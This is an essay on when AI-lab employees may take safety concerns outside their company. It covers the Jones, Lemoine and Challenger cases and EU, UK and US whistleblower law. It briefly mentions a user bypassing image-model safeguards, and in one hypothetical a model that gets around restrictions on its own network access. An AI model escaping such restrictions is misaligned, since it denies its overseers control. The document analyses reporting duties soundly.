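TU Delft's version of De George's conditions requires the employee to make clear both the threat and her objection to it. A researcher who forwards a bad test result without comment has described a threat, but her manager could take it for a routine update. OpenAI warns staff that it may be unable to investigate a misconduct report that is too vague. Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who argued against launching *Challenger*, had earlier written a memo that made both the threat and his objection clear. The Online Ethics Center reproduces its ending, in which he asked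 for a dedicated team to fix a joint in the booster rocket as the top priority and warned that the company otherwise risked losing a flight and the launch pad. A manager in applied mechanics agreed in writing.

A written record matters because people hear the same words differently. On the evening before the Challenger launch, NASA managers spoke by phone with Morton Thiokol, Boisjoly's company. Judson Lovingood later told the Presidential Commission on the accident that he had understood the company to be recommending a delay. Stanley Reinartz, who was on the same call, told the commission he had heard only questions that needed looking into.

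Finding a person who can act is sometimes the hardest part. Shane Jones, an engineering lead at Microsoft, emailed several concerns about an image generator to an address run by the company's Office of Responsible AI. In *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (2024), a letter to a committee of Microsoft's board, he wrote that the address went to five employees, that reports got no tracking numbers, and that he knew of no deadline for a response. A senior leader for the product told him that the Office did not forward such reports to the product's team. An employee who uses the channel her company provides has made a report, even if it never reaches anyone who can act on it. But once she learns that the channel doesn't reach anyone with authority, she should go directly to people who have it, as Jones did.

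Jones also posted a detailed account on an internal forum for senior leaders, where it got more than 70,000 views. He named the prompts that produced harmful pictures and asked Microsoft to withdraw the product. But the people who read a post like this don't necessarily have a duty to answer it.

### Shane Jones at Microsoft

Jones's dispute with Microsoft began with DALL·E 3, the OpenAI model that Microsoft used in its image generator, Copilot Designer. Jones believed he had found a way around some of the model's safeguards against harmful images. According to GeekWire's *Microsoft AI engineer says company thwarted attempt*, he told his managers on 1 December 2023 and, on their instructions, filed a report in the company's security incident system. The security team closed the case the same day because it saw no threat to Microsoft's network or accounts, and suggested that he send feedback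 through OpenAI's website. He did so on 9 December and heard nothing. On 14 December he published a letter on LinkedIn urging OpenAI's board to suspend the model.

Microsoft's lawyers demanded, through his manager, that he delete the letter. He deleted it, but says the lawyers never sent the explanation his manager had promised. On 30 January he wrote to members of Congress and the attorney general of Washington state. On 6 March he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, and to the Microsoft board committee.

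Microsoft and OpenAI say they investigated Jones's original report and found his technique did not get past their safety filters. Microsoft also says that a senior product leader passed his feedback to OpenAI, and that it had recommended its internal channels to him before he went public. Jones replied that he had used them, and that by the evening of 30 January nobody at Microsoft had contacted him to discuss his concerns.

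When he published the LinkedIn letter, Jones had not met any of the three tests. Only thirteen days had passed since his first report, and five since he wrote to OpenAI. The security team had decided the problem was outside its remit, which is different from deciding that it was harmless. An employee should follow a referral like this one, but the time already waited should still count, or a company could pass a report between departments indefinitely. In Jones's favour, he left the details of his technique out of the letter, so it gave little help to anyone who wanted to misuse the model.

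By 6 March his position was much stronger, and his concern had changed. He was now reporting that Copilot Designer added harmful content that users had not asked for. For example, the prompt "car accident" sometimes produced sexualised images of women. The companies' finding about his bypass technique did not cover this, because a rejection settles only the concern that the reviewer examined. Jones had met senior managers responsible for the product. By his account, he asked them to withdraw it or, failing that, to add warnings and raise the age rating on its Android app, and Microsoft did none of these things. More than three months after his first report, he had clearly met the time test. He had arguably met the decision test too, since people with authority had heard him and kept the product on sale, though he received no reasons that he could check.

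He still had not met the steps test, because he wrote to Microsoft's board on the same day he wrote to the FTC, which gave the board no chance to fix the problem quietly first. He could easily have written to the committee in January, when he wrote to the legislators.

Some of the faults were easy to address. After the March letters, Microsoft blocked the prompt "pro choice" and requests for pictures of teenagers with assault rifles, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024). Jones had complained about both in his internal post three weeks before he wrote to the FTC. Other problems remained. Microsoft said it adjusts its filters all the time, so the letters may not have been the only cause of the changes. Jones told O'Brien (*Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*, 2024) that safeguards in OpenAI's ChatGPT already dealt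 with many of the same problems.

### Blake Lemoine and the considered rejection

Jones spent much of this time waiting for an answer. Blake Lemoine, who worked on responsible AI at Google, received one and went public anyway. In 2022 he came to believe that LaMDA, a chatbot system, was sentient. He presented his evidence to the company, but vice president Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Jen Gennai, the head of responsible innovation, rejected it, according to Fortune's *Google employee reportedly put on leave after claiming chatbot became sentient* (2022). Google said its ethicists and technologists had reviewed his concerns and told him there was no evidence for his claim and a lot against it.

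Lemoine took his story to the *Washington Post* in June. Google had by then put him on paid leave for sharing confidential information with third parties, according to Bloomberg's *Google suspends engineer who claimed AI bot had become sentient* (2022). Google also accused him of trying to hire a lawyer for the chatbot. In Lodewick's *Google’s suspended AI engineer corrects the record* (2022), he said he had only introduced the chatbot and the lawyer. Google dismissed him in July.

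Lemoine had received a considered rejection, meaning a decision against him by people with authority who had examined the concern and given reasons. Jones had mostly gone unheard. De George's rule does not distinguish between them. In the wording that Lee reproduces, engineers take a concern higher when they get "no satisfaction" from their superiors, which covers a reasoned refusal as well as silence. If the board refuses too, the engineer has finished. The argument for this view runs roughly as follows:

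1. Employees must report internally first so that the organisation has a fair chance to correct the fault, or to correct the employee.
2. When the highest authority has examined the concern and rejected it with reasons, the organisation has had that chance.
3. Nobody is left inside who could reverse the decision.
4. Therefore the employee has exhausted the channel.

On a rival view, the same rejection should make the employee doubt herself:

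1. Reviewers who understand the subject and have no stake in the answer reject mistaken concerns more often than sound ones.
2. A rejection by such reviewers therefore makes it less likely that the employee is right.
3. Nobody should reveal confidential information because of a concern that is probably mistaken.
4. Therefore a considered rejection weakens the employee's case for going outside, and may remove it.

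De George's first premise is sound, but the second holds only if the reviewer examined the right question with the relevant facts. Microsoft's finding about the bypass technique would not meet that condition as an answer to Jones's later complaint. The third premise can stop being true. If a researcher repeats a failed test and gets a much worse result, the people who rejected her first report might well change their minds, so she owes them another report.

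The first and third premises of the rival argument are the weakest. Many reviewers at a company have a stake in the answer. OpenAI's directors should have less of one than most, because when they make safety decisions they may consider only the company's mission, not stockholders' financial interests. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained this commitment when they allowed the company to restructure, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). A refusal from directors who honour it should carry more weight than one from a manager who wants a launch to go ahead. Several refusals may also amount to only one if each reviewer relied on the judgement of the reviewer below.

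The third premise is too strict, because how sure an employee needs to be depends on what is at stake. In the earlier example, an expert's dismissal lowered an employee's confidence from 50 per cent to about 18. After the same dismissal, an employee who started at 90 per cent, perhaps because she had repeated the test several times, should still be about 67 per cent confident. If disclosing a sound concern would prevent a harm twenty times as bad as the damage from a false alarm, disclosure is worth the risk for anyone more than about 5 per cent confident, including the employee at 18 per cent.

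But this sum treats the employee as the only person making the decision. If ten colleagues have the same evidence and any one of them can go public, the most alarmed of the ten decides for everybody, and false alarms become much more common. An employee should therefore set a higher threshold and ask why her colleagues are less worried. Google made a similar point about Lemoine's claim that LaMDA was sentient. Hundreds of researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA, and Google said it knew of nobody else making such claims, according to Android Central's *Engineer claims Google's AI is sentient*. Colleagues can all be wrong, or too frightened to speak, so their silence is weaker evidence than their considered disagreement.

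The two arguments are compatible because De George's concerns whether the company has had its chance, while the rival's concerns whether the employee is right. Lemoine had not met the steps test, since he had not taken his claim to Google's board. If he had, and the board had also rejected it, he would have exhausted every channel and still had a poor case for disclosure. His main evidence was what a system built to imitate human conversation had said about itself, and such a system could produce the same sentences whether or not it felt anything. Google had an obvious interest in rejecting the claim, but outside researchers did not, and *A.I. experts say the Google researcher’s claim that his chatbot became ‘sentient’* (Kahn, 2022) reports that they overwhelmingly thought he was wrong.

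This exposes a gap in De George's list. He requires convincing evidence only for a *duty* to go public. To be permitted to go public, an employee only has to be convinced that the harm is serious and then use the channels, so a sincere but mistaken person never has to test the belief against anyone else's judgement. Requiring full documented proof for permission would silence too many people. A weaker condition, that an informed person with no stake in the matter would take the evidence seriously, would have stopped Lemoine but not Boisjoly.

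OpenAI asks staff who disagree with a decision to consider whether the people who made it had good intentions, reasoned soundly and debated the matter properly. If so, it says, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". This is reasonable advice for most decisions at work, but it is less helpful when the possible harm is severe, because well-meaning people can debate a question thoroughly and still get it wrong, and the employee may have seen none of the debate.

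### *Challenger* and the ethics of waiting

The *Challenger* engineers had hours to make their case. At about 2.30 in the afternoon of 27 January 1986, a group at Thiokol met to discuss the freezing temperatures forecast for that night at the launch site. They feared that cold would stiffen the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster's joints, and let hot gas escape. On a second conference call that evening, Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12°C), the lowest seal temperature on any earlier flight. George Hardy, a NASA manager, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

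Thiokol's managers left the call to confer. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Around 11 pm the managers rejoined the call and recommended launching. Boisjoly later told the Presidential Commission that managers are entitled to hear an engineer and then decide. "I had my say," he testified, and he saw no point in doing anything further.

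The refusal gave him little reason to think he was wrong. NASA's managers normally made contractors show that a flight was safe. That night, Lund said, Thiokol's staff believed they had to prove the motor would fail, and they couldn't. The managers did have some evidence for their position. Gas had also got past a seal on a flight launched at 75 degrees, and O-rings had held in two laboratory tests at 30 degrees. But reviewers who demand proof of failure will reject many sound concerns as well as mistaken ones. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position to accommodate a major customer.

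Thiokol's managers had overruled the engineers, whose objections never reached the officials with the final say. Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, did not know about the objections, and neither did his superior or the launch director, Gene Thomas. After the first call, Reinartz's deputy at NASA, Lovingood, advised him to alert Aldrich, but Reinartz decided not to. Another NASA manager, Lawrence Mulloy, telephoned Aldrich at about 11.30 pm to discuss the ships that would recover the boosters, but did not mention the seals. Thomas testified that he would have stopped the launch if he had known.

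A telephone call to Aldrich or Thomas might therefore have saved the crew. It would have gone outside Thiokol, but only to officials entitled to the information, not to the public. This is easier to see in hindsight. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept arguing after the conference call, and NASA's managers told him that they would pass on his concerns. The engineers also missed a simpler opportunity to object when Reinartz asked whether anyone on the call disagreed with the new recommendation and nobody spoke. By morning he could tell the director of his NASA centre that the two sides agreed. Robert Ebeling, who had called the afternoon meeting, said ten years later that he should have done more.

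An employee can work out how long it is reasonable to wait by taking the last moment when the harm could be prevented and subtracting the time an outsider would need to act. If a launch director needs an hour to call off a launch at 9.38 am, the engineers can keep arguing with their managers until about 8.30. If a regulator needs two weeks to examine an AI model, it needs to hear about the problem at least two weeks before the release. The company's usual review period does not change this limit, and neither do the deadlines in whistleblowing laws, which serve other purposes.

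Urgency can justify skipping levels of management or telling several people at once, but it does not lower the standard of evidence. It also rarely makes an internal report impossible, since a call to the person in charge takes a few minutes. An employee who has kept a result to herself for a month can't fairly claim there is no time to ask anyone. If a company schedules its review for the week after a release, the review comes too late to affect the decision to release. A company that needs more time for the review can pause the disputed activity. In his letter to Microsoft's board, Jones pointed to Google, which had suspended Gemini's generation of pictures of people after complaints that the pictures were offensive.

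### A failed test six weeks before release

Suppose a lab plans to release a model on 15 March 2027. On 1 February, a researcher finds that the model's safeguards block 70 per cent of requests for help with cyberattacks, but the lab's rules require 95 per cent. She sends her manager the results that day and asks the lab to hold the release until the model passes. The board has a safety committee that can delay a release. A regulator would need two weeks to act, so it would have to receive her report by 1 March.

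| Date | What happens | Test she now meets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | She reports to her manager in writing | None |
| 8 February | Her manager says the team is looking into it, and she writes to the safety committee | None |
| 1 March | Nobody has decided, and two weeks remain | Time |
| 5 March | The safety committee rejects her concern, with reasons | Decision |
| 15 March | The lab releases the model | |
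| 25 March | The full board, the last step, considers her report and refuses to act | Steps |

If she follows the steps test, she has to stay silent until ten days after the release. Under the time test, she can go to the regulator on 1 March, though she should have warned the committee beforehand that she needed an answer by then. If she knows that the committee will meet on 5 March, she has to choose between hearing its reasons and giving the regulator its full two weeks. The committee could spare her the choice by postponing the release. Even OpenAI's 30-day limit for updates, which covers only misconduct, would expire on 3 March, two days too late to give the regulator its full two weeks.

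What she should do after the committee's decision depends on its reasons. The committee might explain that she tested the model without a separate filter, and that with the filter the lab blocks 97 per cent of the requests. If she can confirm this, her concern is resolved. If the committee says instead that competitors have released models with weaker safeguards, it has accepted her result and decided to take the risk. That gives her no reason to think she misread the test, so her case for going outside the lab is about as strong as before. If she has already contacted the regulator, she should pass on the committee's reasons in either case.

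Now suppose the release is on 8 February, a week after she finds the fault. The regulator's two weeks ran out before she could have reported anything. On the first day, she should write to her manager, the head of safety and the committee together and ask for an answer by Wednesday. She may alert the regulator at the same time, but she should not publish the prompts that got past the safeguards. How much the deadline matters also depends on the kind of release. If the model runs only on the lab's own servers, the lab can withdraw it later, so a few more days of internal argument may do limited damage. If the lab publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, it cannot recall them because anyone can keep a copy.

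If employees are already using the model inside the lab, how long she should wait depends on what the failed test measured. Weak safeguards against malicious customers matter little until the model has customers, so the original dates still apply. But if the test showed that the model gets around restrictions on its own network access, it could cause harm that afternoon, and she can't use the release date to decide how long to wait. She should immediately ask the lab to cut off that access while the committee reviews her report. If the lab agrees, she can give the committee the month it needs. If someone with authority over the model refuses, she has the lab's decision on the urgent issue and good reason to call the regulator the same day.

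## What the law requires before an outside report

In the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, an employee whose concern qualifies for protection can usually take it to a public authority without reporting it internally first. A researcher who calls a regulator after her lab refuses to restrict a dangerous model may be morally justified and still lose her job, but her chances of winning it back in court rarely depend on how many internal channels she tried. European and British law normally requires an earlier report only before going to the press or the public. In the United States, an employee who goes public usually has no statutory protection, even if she has already tried everyone up to the board.

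### Going to an authority in the European Union

The European Commission proposed in 2018 that most employees should have to report internally before they went to an authority. The European Parliament pushed for a more flexible system and largely got it, according to eucrim's *Whistleblowing Directive Published*. Under Article 10 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), an employee may report internally first or go directly to the competent authority. National governments must encourage internal reports, but only where the company can deal with the breach effectively and the employee sees no risk of retaliation. The Council of the European Union (2019) explained that internal reports help to resolve risks to the public early and effectively. That is one of the usual moral reasons for requiring employees to report internally first, but here it supports only a recommendation.

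Companies with 50 or more workers must have an internal reporting channel, and an impartial person or department must follow up on reports. The company has to acknowledge a report within seven days. Within three months of the acknowledgement, it must tell the employee what it has done or plans to do, and why. Public authorities also have seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to give feedback, or six months in justified cases. The employee doesn't have to wait for these deadlines to pass, so a researcher in Paris who reports to her company on Monday can write to the authority on Tuesday.

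A whistleblower qualifies for protection if she had reasonable grounds to believe that her information was true and that the directive covered it, so an honest mistake does not disqualify her. She can report a breach that is very likely to happen as well as one that already has. If she then suffers harm at work, a court must presume that it was retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise. The company cannot remove these rights by contract, and it cannot hold her liable for revealing a trade secret if she reasonably believed this was necessary to expose the breach. The directive also covers former employees and people who work for a company's contractors, which could include the staff of an independent evaluator.

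Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has applied these rules to breaches of the act. The act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, secure their models and report serious incidents. An employee who thinks her company skipped a required risk assessment can tell the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The office opened a channel for whistleblowers in November 2025. The directive gives her the same protection whether she reports to an EU body or a national authority.

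The EU amended the AI Act shortly before that date, but probably did not change the whistleblowing rule. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending regulation entered into force on 27 July. The Institute's summary lists a delay to the obligations for high-risk AI systems, new bans on certain sexual material, and simpler paperwork for smaller firms. None of these changes affects how an employee reports a breach. The delay does reduce what she can report, because a company cannot breach an obligation that does not apply yet. But the obligations for general-purpose models are separate and have applied since August 2025.

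The directive takes effect through national laws, some of which list the subjects they cover, so an employee needs to check that her country's law covers the AI Act. Someone in San Francisco can also send the AI Office a report, but a court in Dublin or Paris could do little about her dismissal in California.

### Going public under European law

The directive is much stricter about public disclosure. Under Article 15, an employee who goes public is normally protected only if she first reported to an authority, whether or not she also reported internally, and nobody took appropriate action in time. An employee who raised her concern at every level up to the board, but never with an authority, does not qualify by this route.

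The wait may be long. If the researcher in the earlier example tells the authority about the failed test on 1 February, six weeks before the release, the authority may have until 1 May to give her feedback, or 1 August in a justified case. If she first waits for her company to use all of its time, she will not reach the authority until about 8 May, and its ordinary three months will end in August. What counts as appropriate action could also be disputed. If the authority investigates and explains why it found no breach, a court could easily decide that closing the case was appropriate.

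She can go public sooner if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. The directive gives emergencies and the risk of irreversible damage as examples. A plan to publish the weights of a model that gives usable help with weapons would clearly risk irreversible damage. She can also go public if reporting to the authority would put her at risk of retaliation, or if the authority is unlikely to remedy the breach effectively, perhaps because it is colluding with the company. It is not enough that the company is unlikely to act, since she could still report to the authority.

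The European Court of Human Rights applies a more flexible test. It hears complaints against the 46 countries bound by the European Convention on Human Rights, including the UK and every EU member. If a national court upholds a whistleblower's dismissal or punishment, the European Court can find that the country violated the person's freedom of expression. One of the six factors it weighs is whether the person had another effective channel. The others are the public interest in the information, its authenticity, the harm to the employer, the person's motives and the severity of the penalty.

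The court set out these factors in *Guja v. Moldova* (2008). Iacob Guja, who ran the press office of Moldova's Prosecutor General, gave a newspaper letters that suggested politicians were interfering in criminal cases. The Prosecutor General dismissed him. The court held that an employee should normally report to a superior or another competent authority first and tell the public only as a last resort, when reporting to them is clearly impracticable. But Guja's office had no procedure for such reports, and his superior had known about one of the letters for about six months without showing any intention to act. The court found in Guja's favour even though he had not made a formal report.

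Brigitte Heinisch, a nurse at a Berlin home for elderly people, and her colleagues repeatedly told managers that they had too few staff to give proper care. After the managers rejected a letter from her lawyer, he filed a criminal complaint accusing the company of fraud, and the company later dismissed her. In *Heinisch v. Germany* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that further internal complaints would not have been effective. It did not require her to complain to everyone in the company first, nor did it fault her because prosecutors dropped the fraud case.

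*Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023) matters most for AI companies because the conduct disclosed was mostly legal. Raphaël Halet, who worked for the accountancy firm PwC, gave a journalist 16 documents about the tax affairs of multinational companies, and a Luxembourg court fined him €1,000. The European Court of Human Rights held that the fine violated his freedom of expression. It explained that employees do not always have to report internally first. They may go outside directly if the internal channel is unreliable or ineffective, if they are likely to face retaliation, or if the information concerns the very essence of what the employer does, which a compliance office is unlikely to change.

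Few decisions are closer to the essence of a frontier AI company's activity than the decision to train and release a powerful model. A researcher in London or Zurich could therefore argue that she was free to tell a journalist that her company accepts a danger most people would reject, without first trying the hotline. The company could reply that its safety staff often delay and change releases, so the internal channel is far from pointless. She would also have to satisfy the other factors, and publishing working instructions for a cyberattack would weigh heavily against her.

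### The United Kingdom's sliding conditions

British law gives the clearest example of conditions that get stricter as a disclosure reaches a wider audience. To be protected under the Employment Rights Act 1996, a worker must reasonably believe that her disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show a failure such as a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, or a danger to anyone's health or safety. A researcher at Google DeepMind in London can therefore be protected for reporting a dangerous model that breaks no law, which is a considerable advantage over most American statutes.

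She needs only this belief to report to her employer. To report to a regulator on an official list of "prescribed persons", she must also reasonably believe that the matter falls within that regulator's remit and that her allegations are substantially true. She does not have to tell her employer first. AI staff may have difficulty finding the right regulator. The list includes the Information Commissioner for data protection and the Health and Safety Executive for dangers at work, but a model that could help someone attack a power station does not clearly fall within either remit.

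Disclosures to the press or the public come under sections 43G and 43H. Under section 43G, the worker must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, must not be acting for personal gain, and must have acted reasonably in all the circumstances. She must also meet one of these conditions:

- she has already disclosed substantially the same information to her employer or a prescribed person;
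- she reasonably believes that her employer will harm her if she reports to either of them;
- no prescribed person covers the matter, and she reasonably believes that the employer is likely to conceal or destroy evidence if she reports internally.

The first condition requires only one earlier report of substantially the same information, and that report need not have gone to the board. Shane Jones worked in the United States, so this law did not apply to him, but his case shows how the condition would work. His December report to Microsoft would not have satisfied it for his later complaint about sexualised images, though his internal post in February probably would have.

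When a tribunal decides whether the worker acted reasonably, it considers whom she told, how serious the failure was, and whether it was likely to continue. If she had reported before, it also considers what the employer or regulator did, or could reasonably have done, about that earlier report, and whether she followed the company's own procedure. A worker who ignored a working hotline has a weaker case but does not automatically lose.

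Section 43H removes the need for an earlier report when the failure is "exceptionally serious". The worker must still act reasonably, believe on reasonable grounds that the allegation is substantially true, and not seek personal gain. Parliament did not define "exceptionally serious". A credible risk of mass casualties would surely qualify if the evidence were good, but a disagreement about how to interpret an ambiguous test might not. The worker would learn the tribunal's view only after making the disclosure.

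### California's two routes

Most frontier AI companies have their headquarters in California, where two laws overlap. Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code protects any employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the employer has broken a law or regulation. She may report first to any of the following: a government agency, a person with authority over her, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The section does not cover reports to journalists or reports of dangers that break no law.

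California's *SB 53*, in force since 1 January 2026, partly fills this gap. It protects "covered employees" of frontier developers who report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to deal with the issue. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. Again, they do not have to report internally first, and the developer cannot use a contract to stop them from going to the authorities.

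Both parts of this protection are narrow. A covered employee is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must also come from one of a few causes, such as help with making a weapon of mass destruction or a model escaping its developer's control. Sexualised images of the kind Jones reported would fall far short of this definition.

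An employee may find it easier to show that the company broke its own rules. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it. If the lab in the earlier example had put its 95 per cent requirement in its published framework, releasing the model might itself be illegal, and the researcher who found the failed test would not have to prove that the model was likely to kill anyone. She would have less to report if the framework were vaguer.

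SB 53 also requires large developers to let covered employees report internally and anonymously if they believe in good faith that there is a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. According to the text on FindLaw, the developer must send whoever made the report a monthly update on its investigation. Safety staff therefore have a legal right to updates that company policy may not offer. OpenAI's policy, for example, does not offer them for safety concerns. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) adds that the developer must share summaries of the reports and responses with its officers and directors every quarter, and give employees written notice of their rights every year.

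Under the quarterly rule, a developer does not have to share a report with an officer or director whom it accuses of wrongdoing, according to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*. But the rule does not assign the investigation to someone independent of the accused, so a complaint against a chief executive could still be examined by people who work for him. The monthly and quarterly deadlines also require the developer only to provide information, so it can meet both and release the model in between.

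The California Senate Judiciary Committee described an earlier version of the bill as protecting "employees" who disclosed critical risks or misstatements about how the developer managed them. Later amendments listed by the California State Assembly removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late changes narrowed who was eligible and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

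The criticism of the law's scope is fair, but "illusion" is too strong. As the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out, a developer that fails to comply with SB 53 breaks California law, so any of its employees can report the failure under the older section 1102.5. An engineer who sees that the lab falsified a required safety report is protected even if she does not work on risk. She is not protected for reporting a catastrophic danger that breaks no rule. Legislators could argue that risk specialists are less likely to misjudge such a danger, but engineers outside the safety team may know a model better than anyone, and contractors often do the testing.

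### Fraud, investors and the SEC

Section 806 of the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies in any industry who report certain kinds of suspected wrongdoing. It covers mail, wire, bank and securities fraud, and breaches of the rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. An employee is protected whether she reports to a federal agency, a member of Congress, a supervisor or someone at the company with authority to investigate, and she doesn't have to report internally first. If the company retaliates, she has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor.

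The press is not a safe alternative. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), two Boeing auditors had raised concerns internally about the company's compliance with Sarbanes-Oxley and then spoke to a Seattle newspaper. Boeing fired them for speaking to the newspaper. A federal appeals court held that the act did not protect disclosures to the media, so their earlier reports to managers did not protect them.

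The Dodd-Frank Act offers better remedies to people who go to the SEC. They can sue directly in federal court, usually have six years to do so, and can recover twice their lost pay. Paul Somers, a vice president at the property company Digital Realty, was dismissed after he told senior managers about suspected securities violations. He had not contacted the SEC, and he missed the 180-day deadline under Sarbanes-Oxley. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court unanimously held that Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC. An employee who follows the internal-first condition therefore has weaker protection until she also reports to the SEC. She can avoid most of this disadvantage by reporting to the company and the SEC on the same day, but then the company has no time to fix the problem before the SEC learns of it.

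The SEC also pays rewards, and its rules on them come closer to requiring an internal report. A whistleblower whose information leads to more than $1 million in penalties can receive between 10 and 30 per cent of the money collected. When the SEC wrote these rules in 2011, many companies urged it to make internal reporting a condition of a reward. It refused, but created incentives to report internally. If an employee reports internally and then goes to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats her information as though it had arrived on the date of the internal report, so she keeps her place ahead of anyone who contacted the SEC in the meantime. Most employees therefore have 120 days to go to the SEC if they want to keep the earlier date. If the company investigates and hands its findings to the SEC, the employee can receive credit for those too.

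For compliance staff, internal auditors and some officers and directors, the 120 days are a waiting period. Companies pay these people to find and handle misconduct, and the SEC did not want to reward them for bypassing the system they run. They generally become eligible for a reward only 120 days after giving the information to the audit committee, the chief legal or compliance officer, or their supervisor. If the circumstances in which they learned of the problem suggested that those people already knew, the period starts on the day they learned of it. They need not wait if they reasonably believe that disclosure is necessary to prevent substantial financial injury to the company or its investors, or that the company is obstructing an investigation.

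A compliance officer who reports to the SEC before this waiting period ends may lose the chance of a payment, but her employer still cannot lawfully punish her for reporting. The exception for urgent cases covers harm to the finances of the company or its investors, so a danger to the public would count only if it also threatened those finances.

Securities lawyers are the only group here with a legal duty to report internally in steps like those De George describes. SEC rules adopted under Sarbanes-Oxley require a lawyer who represents a listed company before the SEC to report evidence of a serious violation to the chief legal officer. If the response is inadequate, she must go to the audit committee, another committee of independent directors or the full board. She may skip the chief legal officer if she reasonably believes that step would be futile. Despite this duty, she may also tell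 the SEC what is necessary to prevent a violation likely to cause investors substantial financial injury.

### What Anthropic's listing changes

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 (Scripps News, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*, 2026). The listing brings its staff under section 806, which already covered US employees of Alphabet and Meta. It also makes the company's safety claims more important legally, because investors now rely on them. Suppose Anthropic told shareholders that it had completed a safety test before releasing a model, and an employee knew that it had skipped the test. If a reasonable investor would consider this important, the statement could be securities fraud, and she could report it to the SEC without going to her manager first.

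A company does not commit fraud by taking a risk that it describes accurately. If Anthropic warned investors that a model might help someone make a weapon, an employee who thought the release reckless would have nothing to report under securities law, because the SEC considers whether investors had the facts, not whether the company should have released the model.

The listing also means that Anthropic now needs an audit committee under Sarbanes-Oxley, which adds a new recipient for internal complaints. After a transition of up to a year, every member must be independent of management. The scaling policy does not guarantee this independence for its own reporting channel. The committee's complaints procedure does not cover model safety, but it might cover a complaint about false safety claims in the company's accounts or filings.

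Public shareholders have little direct power over the company. The seven founders jointly hold a share with 50.1 per cent of the vote, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Shareholders who learn of a safety failure can sell their shares or sue, but they cannot vote out the people responsible. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 per cent of their holdings from the first day of trading, but anyone who sells while knowing about a serious undisclosed failure risks an accusation of insider trading.

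### The federal bill for AI employees

Securities law protects someone who is worried about a dangerous model only indirectly. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would do so more directly. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it on 15 May 2025 with five colleagues from both parties. It would protect reports about security weaknesses that could let outsiders steal AI technology, and about breaches of federal law in the development or use of AI. It would also protect reports that a company failed to respond appropriately to a specific danger that AI poses to public safety, even if the company broke no other law.

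That last part addresses the "Right to Warn" signatories' complaint about risks that are not yet illegal. Under the bill, an employee could take such a risk to Congress, the Justice Department or her own boss, and a court could order the company to reinstate her with double back pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. She would not have to report internally first. An internal report would still help her, because it is hard to show that a company failed to respond to a danger nobody there knew about.

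The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, still find gaps for evaluators a lab contracts to test its models and for employees who report breaches of state AI law. The state-law gap is awkward because SB 53 is a state law and Congress has passed nothing comparable. An engineer in Texas who discovered that her employer had violated SB 53 might have no clear protection under state law or the federal bill unless the breach also involved a danger that the bill covers.

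The bill was still pending in November 2026. In late September, Grassley had tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Its supporters outside Congress include 22 groups that wrote to the chairman of the responsible committee, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

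Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats will control both chambers by then. They also describe work on the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill that could override state AI laws. One Democratic sponsor was reportedly rewriting it to override only laws less strict than the federal one. A broader version could remove the state rules that California employees' reports depend on.

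### The rules side by side

Where the table gives no time limit, the employee may report immediately and the recipient has no fixed deadline for a decision.

| Law | Recipient | Earlier internal report needed? | Exceptions and conditions | Time limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Directive 2019/1937 | Competent authority or EU body | No | Reasonable grounds to believe the information is true | Acknowledgement in 7 days; feedback in 3 months, or 6 if justified |
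| EU Directive 2019/1937 | Public | No, but normally an earlier report to an authority | Imminent or manifest danger; retaliation or little prospect of a remedy if she goes to the authority | Normally after the deadline for feedback |
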